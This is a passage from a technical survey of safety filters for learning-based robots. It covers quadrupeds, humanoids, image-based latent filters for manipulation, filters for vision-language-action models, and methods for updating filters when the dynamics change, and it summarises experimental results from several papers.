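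Experiments with a two-legged robot found a similar gap between planned and actual movement. In *Model-Informed Safe Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion via Step-to-Step Prediction* (2026), adding a filter to a policy trained without safety guidance lowered a measure of violations from 1.0 to 0.23. The paper attributes the remaining violations to a low-level controller that may not follow the corrected commands perfectly. Adding the filter to a policy also trained with a safety reward lowered the measure to zero.

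*SAFTER* (Cinun and Hu, 2026) addresses the missing momentum with a quadruped filter that also uses a simplified model, but one in which commands change gradually. The filter checks whether the robot could slow its commanded motion to rest without hitting anything the LiDAR detects. The task policy trains with this fixed filter in place, and the training algorithm calculates how each change in the policy's proposed command would change the executed command. In the simulated environments most unlike those used in training, the robot succeeded in 61.4% of runs. Success fell to 6.2% when the algorithm instead assumed that changes in the proposed command pass through the filter unaltered. The same filter design can thus be used with any task policy, but the robot's success depends heavily on how the policy learned to work with the filter.

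A humanoid's controller can also defeat the purpose of a filter it wasn't trained with. In *Filter-Aware Fine-Tuning for Safe Humanoid Whole-Body Tracking*, Mohnot, Helten and colleagues (2026) put a barrier filter behind learned controllers that make a robot copy a reference movement. In one test, a Unitree G1 had to reach towards a point inside a forbidden zone around a basketball. The controller had trained without the filter, so it kept pushing the hand forward as the filter pushed it back. Operators had to stop five of the ten runs because the robot thrashed violently.

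The researchers then fine-tuned the controller with the filter active. They gave it information about the nearest constraint and recent corrections, and penalised proposals that needed correcting. On the real robot, this cut the time in violation from 47% to 8%, and no run had to be stopped. With a second controller, time in violation fell only from 7.6% to 5.2%, and the average tracking error more than doubled, from 5.5 to 12.2 cm.

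The filter's place in the control system probably matters. Lin and colleagues' filter changes a speed and a turning rate, and leaves balance to the walking controller. The humanoid's filter changes the joint commands, so a correction that protects the hand can disturb the robot's balance. Mohnot and colleagues' filter is designed to limit such disturbances at each step, but it cannot ensure that the controller will respond well at the next step.

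## Filters learned from camera images for robot manipulation

A quadruped can measure its distance to an obstacle with a laser scanner, but a robot arm lifting an open bag of sweets has no comparable measurement of how close it is to a spill. The sweets are out of sight, nobody has a good physical model of how the soft bag and its contents move, and a spill is easy to recognise in an image but hard to define mathematically. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, built a filter for such cases by learning the state, the dynamics and the failure set from recordings.

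### Foreseeing a spill

The first part is a *world model*, a network that compresses each camera image into a list of numbers called the *latent state* z. It also predicts the next latent state from the current one and the robot's action. It trains on recordings of any quality, including failures. People then label the recorded images as failures or not, and a second network, the failure classifier, learns a score ℓ(z) that is negative for failures.

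The classifier recognises sweets only once they are on the table, when it is too late to prevent the failure. The safety critic must predict failures earlier, so it learns the same kind of value as Lin and colleagues' quadruped filter, but without the disturbance. This value is the lowest classifier score the robot would reach if it always chose the safest action. A negative value means that the world model predicts failure whatever the robot does. A fallback policy learns to choose the action with the highest value. The critic and the fallback policy both train in *imagined rollouts*, which start from a recorded image and continue with the world model's predictions, so the real robot does not have to move.

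At each step, the filter predicts the latent state that would follow the proposed action. It allows the action if that state's value is above a small threshold and otherwise switches to the fallback.

Nakamura and colleagues first checked the method on a simulated car avoiding an obstacle, where they could compute exactly which states still allowed the car to avoid a crash. Starting from 250 such states, the image-based fallback kept the car safe in 240 cases, and a fallback trained on the car's true position and heading did so in 246. When the recordings contained no right turns, the critic wrongly marked states as unsafe if only a right turn could save the car. This error was cautious because the missing data concerned an escape, but missing data about a hazard can lead the critic to mark unsafe states as safe.

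In a harder simulation, an arm had to lift a block from between two others without toppling them. In one run, the critic predicted that failure was unavoidable at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, while the classifier detected the failure only at step 28. The researchers also trained an SQRL-style critic in the same world model, with a separate risk-minimising policy. The table covers 50 runs for each version.

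| Filter | Lifted safely | Toppled a block | Did not finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| SQRL-style, risk threshold 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| SQRL-style, risk threshold 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

### The same filter behind three controllers

The hardware test used 1,300 recordings of a Franka arm handling an open bag of Skittles. The arm moved at random in 1,000 of them, picked up the bag cleanly in 150, and spilled Skittles in 150. One filter trained on this data filtered the actions of a human operator and two imitation policies, which are networks trained to copy demonstrations.

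The strong policy learned from 100 careful lifts that held the bag by the middle. The weak one learned from 100 lifts that held it by the closed end, recorded with the opening sealed on the inside so nothing could fall out. With an open bag and no filter, the weak policy spilled in 11 of 15 runs and often lost about 85% of the contents. With the filter, it spilled in 4 of 15. Three of those spills were a single Skittle, and the fourth was 24% of the contents. The strong policy spilled one Skittle in 15 runs, both with and without the filter.

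This is direct evidence that engineers can replace a task policy and keep the filter. Nobody retrained the filter for any of the controllers, and its value describes the best actions available rather than the behavior of a particular policy. But the strong policy left almost no spills to prevent, so its results mainly show that the filter does not obstruct careful lifts. The evidence for protection comes from the weak policy, and chance alone would produce a gap as large as 11 against 4 about 3% of the time. The world model had also trained on 150 spills, so the weak policy's mistakes probably resembled spills in its training data. A policy fine-tuned for a new reward might spill in ways that the recordings do not contain.

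The test also counted spills, not completed lifts, so a robot could avoid spills by never lifting the bag. This mattered in later experiments.

The filter coped less well with a new bag than with a new policy. The researchers replayed a lift known to cause a spill, with the filter on and different objects on the table. The filter still prevented the spill with green and purple Skittles bags, and with a black cloth on the table. It failed with Classic and Peanut M&M's, whose bags are stiffer and more papery, so it had gone out of date in the same way as the car's filter in the rain. With the Classic bag, it intervened before the spill but could not stop it. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the image encoder represented the bags similarly, while the prediction network had only learned how a Skittles bag moves.

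### Scores for actions the critic rarely saw

The fallback policy generates the imagined rollouts that the critic learns from. As the fallback becomes more cautious, the critic gets little data about ordinary task actions, such as dragging the bag along the table. In some rollouts the fallback may never grasp the bag.

This becomes a serious problem when the filter corrects actions instead of replacing them, which is the aim of *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025). Its filter samples candidate actions from both the task policy and the fallback, keeps those that satisfy a control barrier condition with the critic as the barrier function, and executes the one closest to the task policy's proposal. It can score 7,600 candidates in about 10 milliseconds, but it depends on accurate scores for a kind of action the critic has rarely encountered.

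The remedy is to generate half of the training rollouts with the task policy. The test was a replayed diagonal lift that always spilled the sweets when no filter was used. The filter trained on the mixed data slid the bag along the table instead of lifting it. When trained without the task policy's rollouts, the filter produced erratic movements and spilled the sweets in 20% of trials.

The failure classifier caused a second problem. Its score jumps abruptly between safe and failed, so the critic gives nearly all actions a similar high value until the last moment and offers little help in choosing between them. The researchers prove that the critic's steepness is at most the classifier's steepness multiplied by

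max{ 1, (1 − γ)/(1 − γL) },

where γ is the discount factor and L limits how much one step of the dynamics can magnify a difference between two states. The result requires γL to be below 1. A smooth failure score therefore guarantees a smooth critic. The bound does not prove that an abrupt score must produce an abrupt critic, but the experiments suggest that it often does. To smooth the score, the researchers penalised steep changes between safe and failed examples during training, which needed no extra labels.

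They then tested several filters with an imitation policy that had learned both safe and unsafe ways to pick up the bag. Each version had 60 runs, 20 from each of three starting positions.

| Filter | Spilled | Did not lift the bag | Lifted it safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switch to the fallback | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Correct the action, abrupt failure score | 0% | 62% | 38% |
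| Correct the action, smooth failure score | 0% | 20% | 80% |

All three filters prevented every spill, but two of them did so by leaving the bag on the table. Only the correcting filter with a smooth score let the robot lift the bag successfully in most of the cases that would have spilled without a filter.

The remedy for the missing data makes the filter less independent of the task policy. The researchers assume that the task policy is already available and stays fixed while the critic trains. In rollouts generated by the task policy, the critic's training target also uses that policy's next action, so the critic's score for those rollouts partly predicts what the policy will do, like the value network that He and colleagues trained for their running quadruped. Fine-tuning the policy could therefore make the critic less accurate, both by leading to unfamiliar actions and by changing what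 happens after familiar ones. Engineers could retrain the critic inside the world model without risking the robot, but only if the world model accurately predicts the results of the new policy's actions. The researchers did not test a policy that changed.

### Safe outcomes that the model invents

A world model can wrongly predict that an unsafe action is safe. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives the example of a world model trained on recordings in which a simulated car never enters one of two forbidden regions. If the car drives into that region, the model predicts that it will jump to a safe place elsewhere on the map. A critic trained on such predictions learns to rate driving into the region as safe.

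Their method trains several additional networks to predict the next latent state, each giving an average and a spread. The uncertainty u of a step is the entropy of the combined predictions minus the average entropy of the individual ones. Entropy measures how spread out a prediction is, so randomness that all the networks expect largely cancels, while disagreement between them remains. The filter then treats unfamiliar steps as failures by replacing the classifier's score with

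min{ ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) },

where ε is the highest acceptable uncertainty and κ is a scaling factor. Because the critic trains on this combined score, it learns to avoid states from which the robot would have to enter unfamiliar territory. Shithil and Liu's recovery policy, by contrast, takes over once the present situation is already uncertain. Looking ahead gives the fallback a better chance of acting while it still has familiar options.

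Checking whether the predicted state looks familiar would not be enough, because an invented outcome can look ordinary. In a test on the car with no failures in the recordings, a filter that used only the state achieved a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on safe and on unsafe states) of 77%. A filter that used the networks' disagreement achieved 94%.

The limit ε comes from *conformal prediction*, a method that sets thresholds from held-out data. With a chosen probability, the filter will flag no more than a small share of steps as unfamiliar in a new recording of the same kind. This limits false alarms but doesn't guarantee that the filter will notice every unfamiliar step.

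Seo and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated arm pulling the middle block out of a stack of three, from 1,000 starting positions. The arm failed in 41% of runs without a filter, 30% with the original latent filter and 20% with the uncertainty-aware filter. Safe successes made up 58%, 68% and 72% of runs, respectively. The uncertainty-aware filter intervened on 38% of steps, compared with 7% for the original, and left 8% of runs unfinished. With a version that also counted ordinary randomness as uncertainty, the arm failed in 18% of runs but left 28% unfinished. On a real Jenga tower, the uncertainty-aware filter also prevented more collapses than the original.

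Seo and colleagues acknowledge that the networks can agree on a wrong prediction. This can happen when their training data lacks relevant conditions. For example, the networks might all mistake a stiff bag for a soft one that looks similar, though the researchers did not test this.

Information can also be lost before it reaches the critic, because a world model's encoder learns to support predictions and may discard a detail that matters only for safety. If a safe and an unsafe situation have the same latent state, the filter has to treat them alike. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) groups similar latent states and actions into cells and defines the *overlap* as the share of safe steps whose cell also contains an unsafe one. If a cell contains 30 safe steps and one unsafe step, a filter that makes one decision per cell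 can block the unsafe step only by refusing all 31. The overlap is therefore the smallest share of safe steps that such a filter must refuse in order to block every recorded unsafe step.

Mootz and colleagues compared three safety filters on a visual navigation task. The first was a classifier trained on top of an unchanged world model, the second added safety labels to the world model's own training, and the third used a separate encoder trained only on safety labels. The third filter had the lowest overlap, rejected the fewest safe actions and let the robot reach the most goals, so separating safety from the task can help in perception as well as in control. All three filters had the same statistical limit on accepted hazards, but that limit assumes that future hazards resemble those used for calibration. The planner in these tests was fixed, and one that kept learning could produce hazards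 unlike those in the calibration data.

### Constraints supplied at run time

A filter can also become wrong when people change the rule it enforces. A robot sweeping a table may have to keep crumbs away from one corner today and collect them there tomorrow. With the filters described so far, engineers would have to train a new critic.

*AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user specify a constraint with an image of the unwanted outcome. A small network learns to measure how similar two latent states are in the respects that matter, such as the positions of objects. The failure score is the negative of the similarity between the current state and the constraint image. Conformal prediction sets the maximum similarity allowed, using pairs of images labelled as alike or different. Training uses random images from the recordings as constraints, so a single critic learns to avoid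 any of them.

On a real arm sweeping chocolates with a brush, this filter kept the chocolates outside the forbidden distance more than 98% of the time across 30 sweeps with different constraints. Three conventional filters, each trained for one region of the table, could not cover arbitrary constraints. When the picture showed a place between two of those regions, none of them flagged it. On the simulated car, the flexible filter was about as accurate as one trained for a single obstacle, with a fallback that kept the car safe from 92% of starting states, against 91%. However, the similarity network needed 300 recordings labelled with object positions, and the method assumes that the user's picture resembles images from the world model's training.

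Describing constraints in words would be more convenient than specifying them with pictures. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) trained critics that accept constraints such as "avoid the milk box". Part of π0.5, a large pretrained robot model, processes the images, the words and the robot's joint positions, and the critic receives its output. The table shows results from 50 simulated runs per task, with controllers designed to ignore the constraint.

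| Task | Collisions: no filter | Collisions: filter using images | Task success: no filter | Task success: filter using images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move a block past obstacles | 76% | 46% | 100% | 40% |
| Wipe dirt around obstacles | 84% | 72% | 62% | 6% |

The filter did respond to which object the constraint named. When the controller steered towards an object in the block-moving task, the arm touched it in 26% of runs if the constraint named it and in 74% if it did not. With objects the critic had never trained on, the rates were 52% and 60%, so naming the object made little difference. On the wiping task, a filter with exact object positions reduced collisions to 48%, which suggests that perception caused much of the difficulty.

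Tabbara and colleagues used distances in the simulator to label failures for training. They would have preferred to use a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, but none of the eleven they tested was reliable enough. The most accurate, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, recognised 95.2% of safe images but only 56.4% of failures. Another model detected 85.6% of failures but misclassified almost two thirds of the safe images, and two classified every image as safe.

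If the filter's encoder is part of a robot model that also serves as the task policy, fine-tuning that model changes the critic's inputs even if the critic itself stays frozen. A separate frozen copy would avoid this but would require running a second large network.

### Filters for vision-language-action models

A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) such as π0.5 maps camera images and a written instruction directly to robot actions. A collision filter for a VLA has to identify which object the robot is supposed to touch. Earlier filters did this with a separate vision-language model, which was so slow that it could run only once, before the robot started moving.

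In *Your Model Already Knows*, Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a faster source inside π0.5. The model's attention heads weight different parts of the input, and one of them reliably focuses on the object the robot is about to approach. Their filter reads this head at every step, treats all other objects as obstacles, and corrects the action with a control barrier function. They compared it with a filter that received an obstacle's exact position at the start and never updated it. The table gives averages over four groups of simulated tasks.

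| Filter | Static obstacles: collisions | Static obstacles: safe successes | Moving obstacles: collisions | Moving obstacles: safe successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 16% | 76% | 21% |
| Obstacle position set at the start | 21% | 59% | 71% | 26% |
| Obstacles updated at every step | 27% | 57% | 27% | 56% |

The filter that kept its initial obstacle positions was almost useless once the obstacles moved, although neither the policy nor the robot's dynamics had changed. Updating the positions solved most of that problem but made the filter depend on one of the policy's attention heads. Park and colleagues selected that head from four episodes with a frozen model. If fine-tuning moved the signal the filter uses to a different head, the filter could treat an obstacle as the target and stop keeping the robot away from it. Engineers would have to check the head again after every update.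 The filter also prevents collisions only for the robot's hand, so the elbow can still hit things.

Even a correct intervention can leave a VLA in a position from which it has not learned to continue. In *Intervention-Robust VLA*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) address this by keeping the number of demonstrations the same but including different routes to the goal, such as curved paths and paths to the left or right of the usual one. They prove that including these routes brings the training states closer to those the filtered robot will visit, provided the new routes are closer to those states than the usual route is. Nobody can check this condition in advance, because the states depend on the policy, the filter and the surroundings. On a real arm, the method raised the share of safe successes from 0% for the ordinary policies to as much as 90%. Unlike Mohnot and colleagues' fine-tuning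 for humanoids, it does not need the filter during training, so the policy should be less dependent on one filter.

### Detecting danger and choosing an action

A VLA usually produces its actions with some randomness, so a filter can sample several proposals and execute a safe one. *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (Bolla, 2026) studied how good a prediction model must be for this to work. Each proposal covers half a second, and the robot carries out the first half before the filter samples again. The filter simulates the first proposal. If that proposal would break a constraint, the filter simulates 15 others and picks the one with the fewest violations. If all 16 are unsafe, it also tries two short fallback motions that lift the hand. Violations include pushing the wrong object more than 5 mm, pressing too hard and tilting a carried object too far.

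When the filter used the simulator itself as a perfect prediction model, it raised the share of safe episodes by 11.5 to 25.7 percentage points for three VLAs on the LIBERO tasks and for π0.5 on a more varied version of them. On the long LIBERO tasks, the share of safe episodes for π0.5 rose from 70.5% to 94.0%, while its task success fell from 88% to 83%.

Bolla then trained six safety critics on 46,202 decisions made by one policy, using a simulator to label all 16 proposed actions at each decision. The usual measure of a critic is the chance that it scores a random unsafe case as riskier than a random safe one, where 50% is guessing. Across all situations, the five critics that received the proposed action scored between 78% and 86%, and the one that received only the state also scored 86%. When the comparison was limited to proposed actions within a single situation, the five scored only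 55% to 56%. They could recognise dangerous situations but could barely distinguish safe actions from unsafe ones. Learned prediction models did little better, at 57% or below.

This matters for any filter that uses a learned critic to choose among actions, including SQRL and the correcting filter for the Skittles bag. The Skittles filter succeeded on the real arm, which shows that a critic can sometimes guide the choice well enough. But its candidates included the fallback's actions, which probably differ more from the task policy's proposals than those proposals differ from one another. Bolla's critics also had little to learn from, since only 1,641 of the training decisions included both safe and unsafe proposals.

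Choosing a safe alternative also requires more precise perception than detecting an unsafe proposal. In one offline test, Bolla shifted the objects' positions by a median of 2.35 mm. The simulator still detected unsafe first proposals with a score of 95%, but it picked a safe alternative in 61% of cases, down from 100%, compared with 28% for random choice. During full episodes, an error of about 3 mm removed 70% of the filter's benefit on one group of tasks and 34% on another.

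A good fallback reduces the need to choose among the policy's proposals. On the two LIBERO task groups tested with π0.5, all 64 proposals were unsafe in over 40% of the decisions where the first was unsafe. Trying only the two lifting motions whenever the first proposal was unsafe came within 0.8 points of the full filter's safety rate on one group and 3.5 points on the other. This simpler rule still needs accurate predictions for the proposal and the fallbacks, and Bolla's exact simulator was too slow to supply them on a working robot. When the first proposal was unsafe, the full check took 5 to 8 seconds on average, while the robot needed a new decision every quarter of a second.

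## Detecting changed dynamics and updating the filter

Engineers can make a filter fast by computing it in advance, but such a filter doesn't account for what happens afterwards. In *Online Safety Filter for Deformable Object Manipulation with Horizon Agnostic Neural Operators*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that on two simulated tasks, a filter trained offline and then held fixed made the robot less safe than no filter, while a version that ran online made it safer.

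Both tasks take place in water, where a small change in the robot's movement can have large effects. In the transporting task, the robot pushes a cube into a target area with a steady jet of water. In the gathering task, it paddles with a spatula to bring two objects close together. A run counts as safe if the objects reach the required positions and stay there until the end, so this measure of safety is closer to completing the task than to avoiding accidents.

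The filter uses a learned network to predict the objects' path from the sequence of the robot's commands, and a learned barrier function to score their positions. A quadratic program then finds the smallest change to the proposed command that satisfies the barrier condition. The online version repeats this at every step, using the commands the robot has executed so far and the objects' observed positions. An earlier form of the method needed whole trajectories of a fixed length, so Li and colleagues trained their network on command sequences of varying length.

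| Filter | Transporting: safe runs | Gathering: safe runs | Transporting: average unsafe steps | Gathering: average unsafe steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 45.5% | 179 | 167 |
| Trained offline and fixed | 18.2% | 27.3% | 196 | 186 |
| Online | 80.2% | 63.6% | 170 | 160 |

The paper reports no change in the dynamics or the task policy. The online filter doesn't retrain its networks, so its weights are fixed, like the offline filter's. Unlike the offline filter, it has current information about what the robot has done and where the objects are. In one gathering run, the spatula's return stroke stirred up turbulence that pushed the objects apart, and a correction planned without observing this would probably have suited their earlier positions. Li and colleagues conclude that a filter must adapt online to the current policy and dynamics. Their results better support the narrower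 conclusion that a filter needs current observations, which Park and colleagues also found with moving obstacles. The three gathering rates also match 5, 3 and 7 runs out of 11, so they may be based on very few runs.

When the dynamics change, a filter needs more than current observations. On the wet road, the car's filter receives the correct position and speed but still lets the car come too close to the wall. The system has to detect the change and correct its model, safe set or networks. Switching to another ready-made model can take a tenth of a second, while retraining a filter can take hours.

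### Intervening when measurements contradict the model

A filter can respond to a change before anyone has identified the new dynamics. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017) starts from an approximate physical model and treats everything the model leaves out as a disturbance that depends on the robot's state. It measures this disturbance by subtracting the motion the model predicts from the recorded motion.

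A *Gaussian process*, a statistical method for estimating a function from scattered, noisy measurements, then gives a mean and a standard deviation for the disturbance in every state. The designer uses these to set a range that should contain the true disturbance with a chosen probability, such as 95%, and solves the same kind of reachability problem as Lin and colleagues did for their quadruped, assuming the worst disturbance within that range. The solution is a safety value V(x) and a safety controller that raises this value as fast as it can.

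Recomputing V with new data takes seconds or minutes. In the meantime, the system uses each new measurement to update the probability that the disturbance in the present state is still within the old range:

λ(x) = Φ((D₊ − m)/s) − Φ((D₋ − m)/s).

D₋ and D₊ are the ends of the old range, m and s are the updated mean and standard deviation, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The task policy keeps control only while V(x) > 0 and λ(x) > λ₀, where λ₀ is a threshold the designer chooses. Otherwise the safety controller takes over, even if the state is still well inside the old safe set.

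The earlier robot that drifts towards a limit might have a filter that allows for up to 0.5 m/s of drift in either direction. If new measurements give a drift estimate of 0.4 m/s with a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s, λ is 84%. If the estimate is 0.6 m/s with the same standard deviation, λ is 16%. With a threshold of 50%, the safety controller takes over once the estimate passes 0.5 m/s.

Fisac and colleagues prove that a safety controller can still keep the robot safe when the disturbance range it was computed from is wrong in some states. For every level α ≥ 0, the states with V(x) ≥ α form a safe set under the assumed disturbances, and the sets for higher levels lie inside those for lower levels. The controller keeps the robot safe if the true disturbance is within the assumed range everywhere along at least one contour of V between the robot's present value and zero. Intervening early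 leaves more contours that could meet this condition before the robot reaches failure.

The ideal test would therefore compute the probability that at least one contour holds. This requires a joint probability over many states, and the available numerical methods could handle only about 25. The local test with λ needs much less computation but gives a weaker guarantee. When λ reaches the threshold, the safety controller will keep V from falling at that moment with a probability of at least λ₀, but this guarantees nothing about the rest of the flight unless one of the contours holds.

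The researchers tested the method on a quadrotor that learned to follow a vertical path close to the ground. In one experiment it began learning in mid-air with an untrained controller, and it never crashed. In another they switched on a fan, a disturbance the drone had not met before. The drone retreated from the disturbed region when it used the check on λ. Without the check it could hit the ground, even though its filter was designed for the worst disturbance within the assumed range. These flights demonstrate the method but do not give a failure rate. The model also had only two state variables, height and vertical speed, and a motion-capture system measured both.

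How long the filter stays wrong depends on how much old data it has. Suppose the robot has 20 readings of zero drift at one spot, and the drift there rises to 0.8 m/s. If all readings count equally, it takes 34 new ones to bring the average above 0.5 m/s. The filter would respond faster in a place the robot had rarely visited, because it would have fewer old readings there. For conditions that change slowly, Fisac and colleagues suggest adding time as an input to the Gaussian process, so that recent readings count for more.

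### Recomputing the safe set from the old one

A robot that retreats from every surprise will not get far, so at some point it needs a new safe set. Tonkens and colleagues compute one by starting from the old barrier function h instead of from nothing. Their first algorithm, RefineCBF, repeats the update

h_new(x) = min { ℓ(x), h(x) + Δ · max over u of min over d of ḣ(x, u, d) }

at every point of a grid until the values stop changing. Here ℓ(x) is the distance to the nearest failure state, u is the command, d is a disturbance within the current bounds, and Δ is 0.1 seconds. If a new obstacle appears, ℓ falls and the first update removes the obstacle itself from the safe set. The states from which the robot can no longer avoid the obstacle follow more slowly, because each update looks only a tenth of a second further ahead.

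In the hardware tests, the algorithm made 2 to 5 updates per second on a desktop computer with a powerful graphics processor. The car from the first example takes 1.25 seconds to stop from 10 m/s on a dry road, so its filter would need 13 updates to fully account for a new wall. At five updates per second, this would take 2.6 seconds, and the car would travel 26 m in that time. The method therefore suits slow machines, or obstacles that the robot can detect from far away.

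If the updates converge, the result is a valid safe set for the new conditions. Before then, the set can include states that are no longer safe, and RefineCBF can even add more of them. A more cautious version only lets values decrease until the set is valid, then lets the set grow again. Tonkens and colleagues prove that with this version, the set of wrongly included states never grows from one update to the next. This does not guarantee the robot's safety, because it may already be in one of those states when conditions change. If rain starts when the car is 10 m from the wall at 10 m/s, it cannot stop in time, whatever the filter computes. The proof also assumes that conditions change occasionally and stay constant between changes.

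The second algorithm, HJ-Patch, updates only the grid points near the edge of the safe set whose values are still falling, together with their neighbours. In a simulation where a wheeled robot discovered obstacles as it drove, HJ-Patch ran fast enough on an ordinary processor to avoid a collision in 9 of 10 runs. RefineCBF was fast enough only on a graphics processor, and solving the whole problem again was too slow. HJ-Patch can only shrink the safe set, so if the wind rises and then dies down, the filter remains as restrictive as it was in the wind.

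The researchers tested RefineCBF on real machines, against a version that ran the same algorithm but received no information about the change.

| Test | With the new information | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Drone finds a hidden obstacle | safe in 10 of 10 trials | collided in all 10 |
| Drone meets wind from a fan in a narrow passage | safe in 9 of 10 trials | collided in all 10 |

A wheeled robot also found a new route after someone knocked a block into its path, and the results were consistent over five trials. After the drone detected the hidden obstacle, its barrier function settled again in under two seconds.

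The wind test, the only one that changed the dynamics, left out the hardest part of the problem, which is detecting the wind and determining its bounds. The drone had a simulated flow sensor, and the researchers had fitted the wind bounds for different fan speeds in advance. The test therefore shows that the filter can be recomputed in time once the change is known. On a real drone, detecting the wind would add a further delay. The researchers also did not compare the method with a fixed filter designed for the strongest wind, so the test does not show how much the updating gained. The method requires a known physical model, and the updates ran on systems with at most four state variables.

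A trained network could avoid the repeated updates. *Domain Adaptive Safety Filters via Deep Operator Learning* (2024) presents a network that maps environment parameters directly to a barrier function. Lin and colleagues' quadruped network is similar, and its inputs include measured disturbance bounds. Both avoid the delay of recomputing the safe set, but the system still has to measure the new parameters, which must lie within the range covered in training.

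### Choosing among ready-made models

AL-Sunni, Radu and colleagues (2026), in *LBA-CBF*, shorten the detection step by preparing thousands of models in advance. Each one combines particular values of the unknown quantities, such as the wind, the air resistance and the weight of a payload. At every step, each model predicts the present state from the previous state and action. The filter adds up each model's squared errors over the last W steps and keeps every model j for which

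E_j ≤ E_min + η.

E_j is the model's total error, E_min is the lowest total, and η is a tolerance. The filter then executes the action closest to the proposal that satisfies the barrier condition under all the models it has kept. With η = 0, it uses only the best-fitting model. With a very large η, it keeps them all and becomes a fixed worst-case filter.

In the main simulation, the filter ran 50 times a second with a window of five steps, so all data from before a change dropped out after a tenth of a second. With a shorter window, the filter would respond faster, but a single noisy measurement could change the ranking of the models.

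The executed action satisfies the barrier condition under the true dynamics if the set of models includes one whose barrier condition is at least as strict as the true one, the tolerance is large enough to keep that model, and some available action satisfies all the conditions. The set doesn't have to include the true dynamics. Unless the filter keeps every model, the designer cannot calculate the necessary tolerance while the robot is running, so AL-Sunni and colleagues chose it by experiment. If the robot has momentum, the change in dynamics must also not put it in a state that the barrier conditions for the new dynamics already exclude.

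The simulated drone had to descend through five gates between obstacles while carrying an unknown payload that added 30% to its mass. The wind reversed three times without warning. The table gives results from 26 random starting points.

| Filter | Safe | Reached the goal | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receives the true dynamics | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Selects from 11,341 models | 100% | 100% | 100% |
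| Adaptive estimate with a safety margin | 88% | 100% | 88% |
| Adaptive estimate of the outside force | 69% | 92% | 62% |
| Disturbance observer | 62% | 100% | 62% |
| Fixed worst-case bounds | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed model without wind or payload | 46% | 0% | 0% |

The filter with fixed worst-case bounds was safe only because the drone climbed out of the arena within 0.35 seconds and never came back. The three adaptive filters were at a disadvantage because they treated every error as an outside force. A payload also changes how strongly the drone responds to its motors, and only the set of models represented this effect. The comparison is therefore good evidence that the models should include the right kind of change, but less clear evidence that selecting a model is better than continuous estimation.

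A larger tolerance kept the drone further from the obstacles. Over several versions of the course, its median closest approach was 16.7 cm with the best-fitting model alone, 21.0 cm with η = 0.01 and 26.7 cm with η = 0.05.

On a real palm-sized drone, the filter chose among 250,000 combinations of two horizontal forces, with a window of only three steps. The drone flew past an obstacle eight times while a fan pushed it towards the obstacle, and it never crossed the limit. With a fixed model, it crossed the limit in six of eight flights. The drone also hovered safely both with a swinging payload and after the researchers cut the rope.

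In another test, the selected model supplied the tyre friction for a small racing car's planning controller, which included barrier constraints. The car completed six laps on slippery plastic tyres, but crashed on them when the controller used a fixed model fitted to data from rubber tyres. The car with the fixed model also crashed on rubber tyres, so the change of tyres cannot fully explain the crash on plastic ones.

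### Relaxing the filter as its model improves

The methods described so far need a designer who can write down the physics and list what might change. A filter can instead start with a learned model and very tight limits, which it relaxes as data accumulate. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) presents such a system, Dyna-SAuR. Like Seo and colleagues' filter for camera images, its filter learns to avoid both failures and situations in which several networks (seven in Dyna-SAuR) disagree too much about the next state. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism* (Tabbara and Sibai, 2025) similarly trains barrier functions to keep a system away from states unlike those in the recorded data. Dyna-SAuR goes further by repeating the training with new data.

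Each cycle has three stages:

1. The seven networks train on all the data collected so far.
2. The filter trains entirely inside this learned model. It earns a reward of 1 for every step that is both safe and familiar, and a large penalty for leaving that region. A further term discourages it from forbidding more actions than necessary.
3. The task policy trains behind the fixed filter, partly in the learned model and partly during 40,000 steps in the environment. The executed actions and their results join the data for the next cycle.

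As the data cover more situations, the networks' predictions agree in more of them and the next filter forbids less. In one task, a cart had to balance a pole while travelling almost to the end of its track, far from where the first data were recorded. The system reached the goal region over several cycles, with at most one failure in each of ten training runs. On this task and on a two-legged walking robot, it had at least a hundred times fewer failures than the methods it was compared with. Its rewards matched or exceeded those of the other safe methods, though a similar learner without a filter got higher rewards.

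Eisele and colleagues also checked whether the filter relaxed its limits in the right places. They compared the predictions of five successive models of the cart with the true next state on a grid of situations. The prediction error was small in every tested situation that the system treated as familiar, and the models were also accurate well beyond that region. In this test, the limits therefore expanded more slowly than the models' accuracy would have allowed.

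The low failure counts exclude failures during the initial data collection, which had no safety constraints. This collection took 30,000 steps for the cart and 4 million for the walking robot. The walking robot needed so many because the filter has to predict the effects of many combinations of its six joint commands in each state. A stabilising controller generated the data, with noise added to its actions and a completely random action at every second step. Training one filter took about 40 minutes for the cart and 7 hours for the walking robot.

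The dynamics never changed in these experiments, and Dyna-SAuR might not detect a change if one occurred. Like Seo and colleagues' networks, its seven networks can all make the same wrong prediction, so situations that were familiar before a change could still count as familiar after it. New data would eventually contradict the old, but a network trained on both can model different results for the same action as ordinary randomness, which Dyna-SAuR deliberately excludes from its measure of disagreement. At best, the filter would be wrong until the next cycle finished. It would need a separate test for change, such as the one by Fisac and colleagues, and a rule for discarding old data.

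### What the task policy's data leave out

Updating a filter makes it depend on recent data, and the task policy largely determines what those data contain. Fine-tuning the policy can therefore affect a filter that learns online, even if the filter is never trained on the reward.

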